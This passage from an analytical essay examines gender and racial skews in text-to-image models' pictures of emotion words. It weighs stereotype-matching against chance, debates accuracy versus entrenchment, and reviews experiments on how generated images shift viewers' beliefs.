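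When the literature supports both directions, as it does for disgust, any shift will match some of it. The larger share of Black people under "happy" raises the same problem. Psychological research on emotion doesn't predict it, but American minstrel shows long caricatured Black people as carefree and cheerful, and someone who looked for a stereotype after seeing the result could cite that one.

The number of matches is more informative than whether there is one at all. Wei and colleagues list four stereotypes, two about men (anger and disgust) and two about women (sadness and fear). All four words produced more men, which gives two matches. A model that produced more women for all four words would also have two, and so would a random model on average. Two matches out of four is therefore what we would expect from a model that has not learned which emotions people associate with which gender.

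Predictions made before anyone sees the pictures prevent this kind of selection. Fraser and colleagues made such predictions, for example that words for high status and power would produce older, lighter-skinned men. Their hypotheses amount to eight predictions for each of three systems. The results were as follows:

| Attribute | Matched | Contradicted | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
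| Gender | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Age | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 11 |

Eight of the 13 significant differences matched a stereotype. If each difference had gone in a random direction, at least eight would have matched about 29% of the time, so reporting only the matches would make the evidence that the systems reproduce stereotypes look stronger than it is. The evidence for gender looks stronger, with three matches and no contradictions, but chance alone would produce that result one time in eight.

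### Why a mismatch does not clear a model

A model's images can be heavily skewed without matching any known stereotype. "Sad" produced 73.9% men, so a charity that wanted pictures of sad people for a leaflet would get nearly three men for every woman. People generally associate sadness with women, so an audit that looked only for stereotype matches would miss this skew.

The fall in the share of Asian people under all six emotion words is a clearer case. It matches no stereotype described in the research, but people who ask for emotional faces will still see fewer Asian ones.

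A model can also have learned a stereotype that its images don't match. It could associate sadness with women but have a stronger tendency to draw men for all unpleasant words. Suppose unpleasantness alone would raise the male share to 80%, and the link between sadness and women lowered it to 74%. "Sad" would still produce more men than the neutral prompt, even though the model had learned the human stereotype. Comparing "sad" with other equally unpleasant words could reveal the link.

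### Accuracy and entrenchment

Suppose men show anger more often than women. One view is that a model should then draw more angry men than angry women, and that calling this bias confuses a fact with a prejudice. Any set of pictures gives viewers some impression of what angry people are like, and on this view only the real proportions give them a correct one. A developer who imposed an even split would mislead viewers and replace evidence with a personal opinion about how the world should look.

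Experiments on learning from AI give this argument some support. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people to estimate what percentage of moving dots went to the right, and showed them an algorithm's answer after each estimate. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while working with one that overestimated rightward movement made them overestimate it too. Because participants answered first each time, they were not simply copying the algorithm. If people learn from pictures in the same way, accurate proportions should improve their beliefs.

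Accurate pictures could even weaken a stereotype. Someone who believes that men look angry twice as often as women would expect men to make up 67% of angry people in an evenly split population. If the real share were 59%, pictures that matched it would make the person's belief less extreme.

The opposing view is that accuracy does not justify pictures that match a stereotype, because expectations help to create the difference between groups and even accurate pictures can entrench it. Adams and colleagues report that women in traditional relationships appear to suppress their anger and men appear to exaggerate theirs. If women hide anger because others disapprove of it, pictures that show few angry women may strengthen that disapproval and so help to keep the pictures accurate.

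The concern is more serious at scale because a popular model applies the same default to every user whose prompt doesn't specify gender, while one photographer's habits affect a limited number of pictures. Young people may see the most of the model's output. Wei and colleagues cite European survey data in which 63.8% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI in 2025, compared with 32.7% of those aged 16 to 74.

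Small errors can also grow as they pass between people and machines. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and answered "more sad" 53% of the time when the correct figure was 50%. A neural network trained on their answers classified the groups as more sad 65% of the time. New participants answered "more sad" 50% of the time before working with the network, 56% on average while working with it, and 61% by the end. The experiment was about judging emotions, not the gender of the people who show them, but an image model trained partly on generated pictures might create a similar loop.

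These views conflict only when a model's proportions are accurate. A 95.4% share of men for "angry" would be accurate only if men showed anger about 21 times as often as women, and there is no evidence of a difference that large. Both views therefore give reasons to object to this result. They differ on whether to replace it with the real proportions, which nobody has measured, or with a more even mix chosen to weaken the stereotype.

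A weaker version of the accuracy defence requires a model only to match the pictures it was trained on. This standard is easier to test but harder to justify, because photographers, agencies and caption writers decide what gets into the training data. It would allow about 77% of the people generated to be men, and perhaps more if captions that don't mention gender mostly describe men.

### Effects on viewers

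AlDahoul and colleagues ran four experiments with participants from the United States to test whether generated faces change people's beliefs. Participants saw six generated pictures, answered questions about each and then estimated a percentage. A comparison group of 135 people per question gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

| Estimate | Uniform pictures | Varied pictures |
|---|---|---|
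| White share of US chefs, dietitians or journalists | All White | Six races |
| Male share of US accountants, mathematicians or tailors | All men | Half men |
| Middle Eastern men with beards | All bearded | Varying facial hair |
| Middle Eastern women who wear head coverings | All covered | Half covered |

In all four experiments, varied pictures reduced what the researchers count as bias. Uniform pictures increased it in three experiments, but in the other they had no significant effect on estimates of how many people in an occupation are White. Whether participants believed the pictures came from AI or an artist made no significant difference.

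The uniform pictures resemble what users get for "angry". If someone drew six pictures at random from the audit's 8,000 angry faces, all six would show men about 75% of the time, compared with about 4% for the neutral faces. But the experiments did not include emotion prompts, so they do not show whether pictures of angry men change beliefs about anger. They also measured estimates immediately after people had seen the pictures, so they do not show how long any change would last. A lower estimate is less stereotyped but not always more accurate, since six varied pictures could lead people to underestimate how many dietitians are White.

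Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with a less direct task. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. 85% of the pictures showed White men. Afterwards, participants chose the White man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A control group saw abstract patterns instead, and its choices did not change significantly.

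Generated pictures may also influence people by limiting what they can choose. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults, who made fewer biased choices when fewer of the available pictures were stereotypical. Making people aware of the problem did not stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless. Someone who needs a picture of an angry person and gets four men will probably use one of them, whatever they believe about who gets angry.

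If these effects extend to emotions, they need not all strengthen stereotypes. Pictures for "angry" would reinforce the belief that anger is masculine, but pictures for "sad", about three quarters of which show men, might weaken the belief that sadness is feminine. The skew for sadness would still be a bias in the sense that it departs from the neutral baseline.
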